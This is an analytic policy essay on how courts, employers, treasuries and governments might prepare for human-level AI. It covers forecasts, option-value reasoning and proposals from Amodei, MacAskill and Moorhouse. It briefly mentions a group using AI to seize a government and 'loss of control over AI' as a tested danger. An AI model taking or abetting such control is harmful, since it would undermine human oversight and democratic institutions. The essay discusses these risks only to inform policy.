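# Planning for human-level AI that may arrive within ten years: what courts, employers, treasuries and governments must decide beforehand

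## Human-level AI within ten years and the institutions that assume thinking is scarce

Human-level AI is AI that can do most economically valuable thinking work at least as well as people can. Many specialists give it a real chance of arriving by 2036. Others expect it around the middle of the century or later, and a few think it impossible. The disagreement matters outside computer science because courts, professions, tax systems and governments developed when skilled thinking was slow, expensive and limited by the number of people who could do it. That scarcity has effects people rarely notice. For instance, it keeps the number of lawsuits within what judges can hear, and it makes most adults' work worth paying for. Legislatures and courts would need years to write rules to replace it, and some decisions may be needed before anyone can tell which forecasters were right.

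### What counts as human level

Most writers call human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The phrase "most economically valuable work" comes from OpenAI's charter, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition. That paper is a review for the research institute RAND; language models drafted most of its prose and the researchers checked it. Thinking work includes drafting, diagnosis, accounting, design, teaching and management, but not plumbing or the lifting that nurses do.

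The definition is still ambiguous. "Most" could mean 60% of tasks or 95%, and the human standard could be an average employee or the best specialist alive. The definition also sets no limit on cost, although a machine that matches a paralegal at fifty times her wage would change little in a law office. Forecasters interpret these points differently, and their predicted dates differ by decades as a result.

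Today's systems make the line for human-level AI even harder to draw, because their abilities are so uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in a picture. A system could therefore send a court large numbers of competent pleadings while falling well short of human level overall.

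### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasts often merge three events that Sarma and colleagues keep apart. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people have worked that capability into widely used products or routines. Society changes when the effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. For example, a laboratory may have a model that can settle any insurance claim as well as an experienced adjuster before anyone outside the laboratory knows. Later, insurers connect the model to their records and let it decide claims. Later still, the number of working adjusters falls, and the fall appears in employment statistics.

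Computer scientists usually forecast the first of these events, and economists the last. For example, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI-company employees and three other groups how AI will affect the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

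Nobody knows how long the gaps will last. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, including more than half the population in some countries but probably less than a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Those counts include people who ask a chatbot for a recipe, so they don't measure full deployment. An insurer has to deal with contracts, regulators, old databases and its own staff before a model settles claims.

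*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) projects that models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030 if the recent trend holds. The projection draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output on text-based tasks from their own kind of work. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success means "minimally sufficient" quality, a lower bar than doing the job as well as a good employee, so reaching the projected rates would not by itself amount to human-level AI. The projection also covers only what models can do, and employers will decide separately whether to use them.

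### The dates forecasters give

Several groups forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from volunteers and scores them for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at the main machine-learning venues since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in August. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given a personal estimate.

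| Forecaster and date | The event | Even odds by | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The site's "first general AI system", with a robotics test among its conditions | October 2032 | More than half |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal" AGI, roughly the kinds of thinking people can typically do | 2028 | More than half |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | "Automated Coder": the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | Before 2030 (60% by January 2030) | More than 80% |
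| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Roughly 15% |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Roughly 30% or more |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 | Roughly 10% |

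The three lowest figures in the last column are rough calculations from the published forecasts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the panel's median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about 20% by 2039, and a straight line from zero today to that figure gives about 15% by 2036. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply. Without the condition that it happens before 2100, the same multiplication puts the panel's even-odds date in the late 2050s rather than 2050. Quoting only 2050 therefore makes the panel seem more confident that AGI will arrive this century, and less open to an early arrival, than it is.

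For AI Impacts, the spread of forecasts has to come from the previous survey round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2025). In 2023, respondents put the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between those two points gives 28% in 2036, and the median date has since moved five years earlier. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, respondents gave 10% by 2037 and 50% only by 2116.

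That last contrast shows that survey answers depend partly on how the question is worded, which ought to trouble anyone who quotes a single date. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not take over. Yet in the newest round the two answers are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

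Different definitions also explain some of the gap between the groups' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much stricter than "most thinking work, at least as well as people", since it requires top-tenth performance in every office occupation at an affordable price. The panel's probability for the looser definition should therefore be higher than 15%. Metaculus's definition may be too strict in one way and too loose in another. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its robotics test may push the date back, but it has no test for long projects or original scientific insight, so systems that could not do most remote jobs could still qualify. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually keen on AI. The AI Impacts survey may be biased the other way, because only about 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers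 from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

The AI Futures Project's entry in the table covers only programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, gives a simple version of the reasoning. He estimates that AI now makes software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months. He expects companies to prefer AI to their engineers once the speed-up reaches twentyfold. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which ends in the first half of 2028. The starting figure is the weakest part of this estimate. Anthropic staff surveyed in April gave answers averaging fourfold, while a study by the evaluation group METR found a gain of only 4% to 20%, a range METR itself considers too low. Halstead's own model gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly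 90% by January 2035, but he cut these to 60% and 80% because the model may have missed something. All the project's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they would be too early if a government slowed it down.

The forecast dates in nearly every series have moved earlier. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. The AI Impacts median was 2061 in 2016 and is now 18 years from the date of the survey. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within a few months, although FutureSearch records that he and his colleague Eli Lifland had pushed their AGI dates later during 2025. Sceptics reply that forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The newest AI Impacts median fits that pattern,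 but the 2016 median was 45 years away, so this series at least has not kept a fixed distance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later did about equally well, so the short record of accuracy does not favour either group.

The newest figures come from a poll that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled think AGI already exists, another 24.3% expect it within two years, and 19.4% expect it in three to five. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. 52.4% think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. With only 103 online respondents,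 the poll is weak evidence, useful mainly as a sign that researchers now disagree about whether AGI already exists as well as when it might arrive.

Forecasts of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 range from about one in ten to well over half, depending on the forecaster and the definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts gave an average 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter to society at least as much as electricity did. That is more than three times the rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their answers imply. On their view, institutions are likely to face a very large change whether or not human-level AI has arrived.

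### What scarcity does for institutions

A tenant whose landlord wrongly keeps her deposit often has a good claim but does not sue, because she would have to find the statute, draft the claim, pay a fee and perhaps lose a day's work, all for a modest sum. The time, skill and money needed to make a request act as an effort filter that limits demand. The filter is a poor one because it stops valid claims as well as frivolous ones, but the number of judges and clerks depends on it. It can fail long before human-level AI arrives, because a program that drafts a passable claim in ten minutes is enough to remove most of the effort.

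People also treat difficulty as evidence of quality. A patient who cannot judge medicine relies on a licence that took its holder years of study to earn. Peer review, in which a journal sends a manuscript to specialists before publishing it, depends on difficulty too. An editor who receives forty pages of careful argument can assume that somebody worked on them for months, and will ask two or three busy specialists to read them. Once a machine can write the forty pages in an afternoon, the editor can infer very little from their polish and must rely on the specialists' judgment, with no more specialists available than before.

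The third job is the one most people feel directly. An accountant's employer pays her because it has no cheaper way to get the accounts done. The treasury takes income tax and social contributions from her pay, she lives on the rest, and part of her contributions may finance the pensions of people already retired. If software does the accounts, she loses that pay but still has rent to cover. The money goes instead to the software's vendor, to the employer's shareholders or, through lower prices, to customers. Governments tax these recipients at different rates, and some of them are abroad.

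Finally, rulers rely on other people's thinking to govern. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. Officials can check a ruler by refusing, delaying or warning the public, but the check is imperfect because the ruler has to find only one who will comply. A government that could hand the work of investigators, clerks and analysts to software would have fewer people to persuade.

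These four jobs would not all fail at the same stage. The effort filter stops working when ordinary people have cheap drafting tools. Wages come under pressure when employers reorganise work around AI, which may take much longer. The check on rulers could weaken early and unseen if a government obtained a capable system before the public did. A forecast date for human-level AI is therefore a rough guide to when any particular institution will run into trouble.

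| Institution | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Civil courts | Suing takes enough time or money that most grievances never become cases | Claims outrun judges' hours; courts let queues grow, raise fees or automate part of the work |
| Public agencies | Each application, appeal or comment cost somebody some effort | Staff cannot read everything, and volume no longer shows how much people care |
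| Scientific journals | A competent manuscript took months of skilled work | Submissions swamp reviewers, and polish stops being a sign of sound research |
| Licensed professions | Few people can do the work, and examinations identify them | Clients can get comparable advice elsewhere; the licence protects a price or marks who answers for mistakes |
| Employers | Juniors' routine work pays for turning them into seniors | Entry-level posts disappear, and experienced staff run short later if firms still need them |
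| Liability law | A person made each important judgement, and a court can examine that person's care or intent | Victims struggle to show who was at fault, while developers and users blame one another |
| Treasuries | A large share of income takes the form of wages, which are easy to tax at source | Revenue can fall even as the economy grows, because income shifts to profits and across borders |
| Unemployment insurance and pensions | Most people who lose a job find another, and enough people in work pay in | Claims rise while contributions fall |
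| Governments | Rulers need many willing officials, soldiers and taxpayers | Fewer people are in a position to refuse an unlawful order |

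## How to tell whether a decision must be made early

A decision must be made early when its lead time exceeds its warning time and being late would do serious harm. Lead time is how long an institution needs from deciding on a change to having it work. Warning time is how long before the harm the evidence becomes clear enough to act on. For example, a river town might get two days' notice of a flood from gauges upstream. It can fill sandbags in an afternoon, so it loses nothing by waiting for that notice. But a flood wall takes five years to build, so a council that waits for the gauges has in effect decided to go without one.

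People who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive can all accept this rule. They differ in their estimates of how much warning there will be, how much harm acting late would do, and how much harm a mistaken early measure would do. The expected arrival date alone does little to determine which decisions must be made early. A government that expects human-level AI in 2045 may still have to start reforming pensions now if the reform would take twenty years to work. One that expects it in 2029 can put off anything a minister could change in a week.

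### What waiting is worth

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until she knows more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea for decisions about land. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Leaving a forest standing keeps both options open, because planners cannot get it back after they build the road.

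Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a choice over two periods. In an invented example, a road built now brings a benefit of 1 in this period and 6 in the next, while the forest will be worth either 10 or nothing in the next period, with equal odds. A planner who compares averages sees 6 for the road and 5 for the forest, so she builds at once for a total of 7. If she waits instead, she gives up the 1 but learns what the forest is worth before choosing. Half the time she keeps a forest worth 10, and half the time she builds a road worth 6, so on average she gets 8.

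The option value is E[max(forest, road)] − max(E[forest], E[road]), where E is the average over what might happen. In this example it is 8 − 6 = 2. It can never be negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses beforehand. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Henry proved that even planners who don't mind risk make irreversible decisions too often if they replace uncertain benefits with their averages. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, shows that a firm should commit only when it would lose more by waiting than the information it would gain is expected to be worth. In the forest example, the planner loses 1 by waiting and gains information worth 2, so the planner should wait.

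The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount built. Later theorists found cases outside those limits in which expecting to learn more is not a reason to hold back. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reworked several of these cases and concluded that the real exceptions are few and probably unimportant in practice.

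Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whatever the planner did. Much of the evidence about AI does arrive this way, as companies release models and statisticians count jobs. But a government cannot learn how people will respond to a new benefit until it pays the benefit to somebody, so for questions like this it will learn more from a small trial than from waiting.

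### Bad early laws and missed deadlines

In the forest example, option value favors waiting because waiting protects the forest and building cannot be undone. With public policy, both acting and failing to act can be hard to undo, so option value can also favor acting early. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) studies this problem for pollution. A power company that installs scrubbers on its chimneys cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years after emissions fall, so there is also a reason to act early. Because these reasons conflict, a government cannot decide whether to hurry from uncertainty alone.

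Uncertainty can be a strong reason to wait. In the simplest version of Pindyck's model, the damage from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time, and the government can pay once to end emissions for good. If it knew the future, it would pay as soon as the damage avoided matched the cost. Because it doesn't, it waits until the damage avoided is some multiple of the cost, and that multiple grows with the uncertainty. At an interest rate of 4%, and with damage that has no trend but typically moves by 20% a year, the multiple is two. Pindyck also notes that governments rarely face a choice between acting now and never acting, and can start with a limited policy.

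Institutions preparing for AI risk adopting rules that become hard to repeal, but they also risk waiting until a new law can't quickly undo the damage. If a legislature requires a licensed lawyer to sign every will that software drafts, within a few years some lawyers will earn much of their living from those signatures. They will fight repeal even if the software has become more reliable than they are. If the legislature instead does nothing while law firms stop hiring trainees for six years, a law passed in the seventh year can't supply the lawyers who would by then have had six years' experience.

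A long delay between decision and completion weakens the case for waiting. The models described so far assume that a decision takes effect at once, but a firm that needs six years to open a factory cannot wait for a boom to begin and still profit from it. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* reports that uncertainty discourages investment when the delay is short, but can bring investment forward when the delay is long enough. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that once the delay passes a certain length, and if future money counts the same as present money, the best plan under uncertainty is the same as the best plan under certainty. Both results concern firms and apply to courts or treasuries only by analogy.

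### The Collingridge dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the dilemma as a conflict between knowledge and control. For example, motorists had put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators began to clean them up.

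Collingridge counted long lead times among the reasons mature technologies become so hard to change. Rather than rely on better prediction, he advised governments to prefer decisions they can reverse, correct and adapt. A legislature might, for example, pass a law that expires after five years unless members renew it. An expiry date limits the harm from a bad early law, but it does little for people who needed the law to be permanent, such as an insurer deciding whether to enter a new market.

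The dilemma is also less severe in some fields than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation and nuclear power, where regulators kept deaths low even though engineers could not fully predict failures. A few technically competent organisations ran the equipment and built in several layers of protection. Car exhaust and similar pollution were easier to regulate for a different reason. Regulators understood how the pollutants did harm, even when the engines were new. The article puts AI among the hard cases. The name covers many different capabilities, so a law aimed at "AI" may catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Clumsy attempts to ban cloning had a similar problem, and researchers sidestepped them.

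That warning applies more to laws about AI in general than to most of the decisions institutions face. A court can count new claims, and a treasury can count payroll tax receipts, without defining AI. A higher filing fee or a new tax on profits works the same way whatever software people use. The problem resembles car exhaust, a familiar harm from a new technology. Regulators can start late on that kind of harm and still catch up, but only if the damage done in the meantime can be repaired.

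### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a system to pay people if AI destroys a large share of jobs. The system costs 2 units of money and takes four years to build. Once mass job loss begins, each year without the system costs the country 10 units. Clear evidence that the losses are coming appears one year before they begin. The example uses no discounting, so a cost ten years away counts as much as a cost today.

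If the government builds now, it spends 2 whatever happens. If it waits and the job losses never come, it spends nothing. If it waits and they do come, it starts building one year before they start and finishes three years late. Those three years cost 30 and the system still costs 2, for a total of 32. If p is the probability of mass job loss, waiting costs 32p on average, so building now is cheaper when p is above 2/32, or 6.25%.

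Early designs may fail, because nobody yet knows which workers will need the money or for how long. Suppose half of these designs prove useless. A government that builds now pays 2 and, if the job losses come, still has a one-in-two chance of facing the full cost of 32. If p is the probability of the job losses, its average cost is 2 + 16p, so building now costs less on average than waiting only when p is above 12.5%.

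| Warning time | Cost of having waited, if job losses come | Build now if p exceeds | Build now if p exceeds, when half of early designs are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 32 | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Two years | 22 | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| Three years | 12 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Four years | 2 | Never | Never |

With four years of warning, the government can start when the evidence appears, still finish on time, and save the 2 if the job losses don't happen. Waiting is then better unless the job losses are certain.

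We can compare the forecasts with these thresholds if p is the chance of mass job loss, not of human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a chance of roughly 15% that AI will meet their demanding definition by 2036. If human-level AI had a 50% chance of causing mass job loss, p would be 7.5%, which is enough to justify building the payment system now if early designs are reliable, but not if half of them fail. Someone who puts the chance of human-level AI at 60% would get a p of 30% on the same assumption, and would build now in either case if warning were short. The two forecasters would then disagree about whether to build now only if the design is unreliable, so a better study of the design might do more to settle their disagreement than a better forecast.

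The example leaves out the option of doing part of the work now. If the government spends 0.5 now on the legislation and payment records, the remaining work takes one year and costs 1.5. The government can then finish on time with one year's warning, at an average cost of 0.5 + 1.5p. That is cheaper than building everything now unless job losses are certain, and cheaper than waiting if p is above about 1.6%. The advantage disappears if the records go out of date or a later parliament repeals the law.

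The calculation also leaves out timing. *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning with uncertain forecasts, warns that AI may disrupt plans that mature only after it has transformed society. If the job losses would begin two years from now, a system started today would still be two years late. Building now would then cost 22, compared with 32 for waiting, so it would still help, but the threshold would rise from 6.25% to 16.7%.

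An early system can also do harm. If the half of early designs that fail also cost 4 each to dismantle, the 12.5% threshold doubles to 25%. Discounting would generally raise it further, since the government pays for the system now and the harm it prevents comes later. Better AI might shorten the four years of work, which would favour waiting. A single total also doesn't show how the losses are divided. Taxpayers pay for building too soon, while people without jobs bear most of the harm from building too late.

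### Choosing when nobody agrees on the odds

If a government cannot agree on p, it can use robust decision-making. Planners list plausible futures, test each action against all of them, and prefer an action that does acceptably well in all of them to one that does best in the most likely future. In the example, building a working system that is never needed wastes 2, while waiting and turning out to be wrong costs 30 more than necessary. A planner who wanted to limit the worst mistake would therefore build, without needing a value for p.

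In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND take this approach to national security. They advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping its long-term options open, rather than trying to win or restrict the race. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to policy in general. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and the RAND researchers think governments should use AGI forecasts in the same way.

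Sarma and colleagues begin their chapter on strategy with a common argument that preparing too much for AI is less harmful than preparing too little. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If the transformation comes only in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for expert staff and ways of testing AI, but they could use both anyway.

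The rebuttal is that preparing too much also does harm, which is harder to see. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present problems. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, restrictions can block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much can also justify almost any expense if the imagined disaster is large enough.

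The argument for preparing early is strongest when the preparation is cheap and has other uses. The worked example suggests that it weakens quickly as the price rises. If the payment system cost 20 instead of 2, waiting would cost 50 when the job losses came, and the threshold for building now would rise from 6.25% to 40%. Expert staff are close to the cheap end. A law that keeps small firms out of a market may be nearer the expensive end, even if it costs the treasury almost nothing.

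Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much each depends on when transformative AI arrives, rather than choosing between the two arguments. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination are worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, or through some quite different technology. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if it is coming soon, while a wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense only if it is further off. Officials who choose either should say which dates they are assuming and when they will review the decision.

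They also argue that different policies should respond to different evidence.

| Policy | Evidence to act on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Tests that show a dangerous capability, before the model's release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists |
| Research and innovation | None; support continues whatever the forecasts | Research programmes, training and computing centres take years, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
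| Jobs and training | Measured changes in employment, wages and productivity | Governments can match their response to the actual disruption |

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should plan for security by assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. They add that officials need access to models before release so that they can gather the evidence. Officials cannot judge from a laboratory capability alone how much the danger has grown, because an attacker may still lack materials or skill.

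A government can wait for measured job losses before it pays out more support, but it must start preparing earlier because, the RAND researchers warn, the means of responding take years to build. It needs room in its budget for larger unemployment payments, capacity to retrain people, and benefits that workers keep when they change employers. Even with this preparation, retraining may fail if AI takes over so much office work so quickly that comparable new jobs never appear. The researchers also don't expect any fixed threshold to trigger the right response automatically.

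The shortest forecasts, which put human-level AI before 2030, leave too little time for many of these measures. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to begin at once and prioritize what they can finish quickly. This could lead governments to neglect the slowest reforms, which need the earliest start if the later forecasts are right. A pension reform that takes twenty years will not be ready by 2030, but it could be ready by 2050 if work starts now.

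## The case for preparing now

People who want governments to start preparing now usually accept the reasoning about lead time and warning time, and also expect AI to speed up change, which would give institutions more decisions to make and less time to make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) develop this argument at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Both work at Forethought, a group that studies how societies could handle very rapid progress in AI.

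### A century of change in ten years

The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than twentyfold a year, because models are getting smarter and cheaper to run and companies keep buying more chips. For training alone, developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as effective each year.

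If AI did one ten-thousandth as much research as people do today, and its research grew twentyfold a year while theirs hardly grew, it would catch up in a little over three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could overtake human researchers even if improvement slowed to half its present rate, and could then grow another millionfold within a decade. They conclude that a hundred years of technological progress would probably happen in fewer than ten, which they call an intelligence explosion.

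"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates what much faster technological progress would demand of governments by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. On that timeline, scientists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

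If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen sooner. But people would not think ten times as fast, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because of this rule.

The growth figures measure effort, and twenty times the effort need not produce twenty times the discoveries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* partly allows for this by predicting faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the trends may stall, but they still put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above one half and think it could easily start in the next ten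 years. Even change at twice the usual pace would cause trouble for a legislature that takes four years to pass a law, so the case for preparing doesn't depend on a century of progress in ten years.

### Why advanced AI may come too late to help

The earlier example of a payment system assumed four years of work. A sceptic might reply that advanced AI could design the system in a week, so anything officials do by hand today is wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. If AI will soon be much better at finding new drugs, searching for them by hand now helps only until that AI arrives. But they think the argument fails for other problems, for several reasons.

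Some dangers come before the AI that could deal with them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government. It would then control the more capable systems that followed, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power. AI might also damage public debate before anyone has AI good enough to help manage the damage.

In other cases, the opportunity to act will pass regardless of how capable AI is by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Diplomats may decide who can mine asteroids while hardly anyone cares, and those rules could still be in force when AI and robots have made the mining profitable. Governments are also setting precedents for autonomous weapons that could last.

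Many reforms also have long lead times, and AI can shorten only the analysis, which for many reforms is the smaller part. AI might draft a treaty overnight, but governments would still have to consult their parliaments and allies. Voters who want different leaders in office when powerful AI arrives may have to elect them years before. Even if software could design a flawless pension reform in an afternoon, a woman retiring next year couldn't go back and save more.

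The last reason to prepare now is that rivals have more reason to bargain before they know who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have some chance of being first to build AI far beyond human ability, and that the winner could dominate the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and wealth than a 20% chance of all of it. Both give the same share on average, but the gamble usually yields nothing, and 20% of an enormous fortune is a great deal. Both countries therefore have a reason to promise to share before either wins, since the winner would gain nothing by agreeing afterward.

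This last argument is weaker between countries than within them. A winning country would by assumption be strong enough to break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard. Inside a democracy, courts and elections already give some force to rules made in advance. Almost every American might support a law against any small group taking control of the government if it were proposed before anyone knew which group that would be.

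Many of the recommended preparations are cheap. They include giving civil servants who do sensitive work secure access to the best AI models, and offering technical experts enough pay to recruit them into government.

### From disclosure to compulsory tests

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei worries mainly that legislation is too slow. Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. If progress continues for only another year or two, he expects the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The systems described in a bill introduced today could therefore be long out of date by the time it becomes law.

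Until this year, however, he asked for little more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 he thought AI might one day help somebody make a biological weapon, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have made companies take useless precautions and miss the important ones. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. These were meant to get developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, so that legislators could later use that evidence to write a better law.

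Amodei believes the evidence now exists. He points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that convinced him leading systems could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He now wants the government to regulate the most powerful models as it does airliners, with compulsory tests and the power to block or reverse a release. His essay also proposes taxes and income support in case many jobs disappear. In September, he also called for slower development.

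Anthropic (2026) gives the details in a framework published with the essay. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Current federal policy is much milder. An executive order from June 2026 invites companies to submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners and rules out compulsory licensing, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

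Amodei's change of position is consistent with option value, since he waited only while waiting was producing information. The compulsory tests he now wants will take time because they need competent testers. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not exist, yet its framework would give developers only six months from the law's enactment to start using such evaluators. OpenAI's rival proposal would not let the evaluator block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) finds that most of what even that proposal needs has yet to be built, much of it by policymakers. Congress could pass a testing law in a month and then wait years for it to work, so there is good reason to start training testers before anyone agrees on the law.

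Amodei argues that regulators should also prepare for the benefits of AI. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process. If AI produces many more promising drugs, a backlog will form. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept a computer simulation in place of, say, toxicity tests on several animal species. If simulations never become good enough, the regulators will have lost some staff time.

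### Laws passed in alarm

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, worries more about what legislatures will do in a hurry. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he predicts that once human-level AI disrupts jobs and politics, governments will become much more willing to take drastic measures, some sensible and some disastrous. This is because, he argues in *Seductive Salience*, laws on a subject of intense public concern follow the public mood more than the merits. If unemployment rises for any reason, politicians will blame AI. People who want good laws should therefore work out beforehand the best version of whatever politicians are likely to demand.

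*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a post by gabsherm about AI crises, summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's view that chances to pass major legislation are short and hard to predict, and that groups with finished proposals and good contacts have the most influence when one comes. Delay may also make the eventual response harsher. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* argues that political pressure grows the longer Washington puts off serious policy.

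Texas is a partial example. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Governor Greg Abbott had welcomed investment in data centres, but froze new grid connections for them in August 2026, while running for re-election. Alarm may not fully explain the freeze, since the power requested had exceeded five times the grid's record peak demand.

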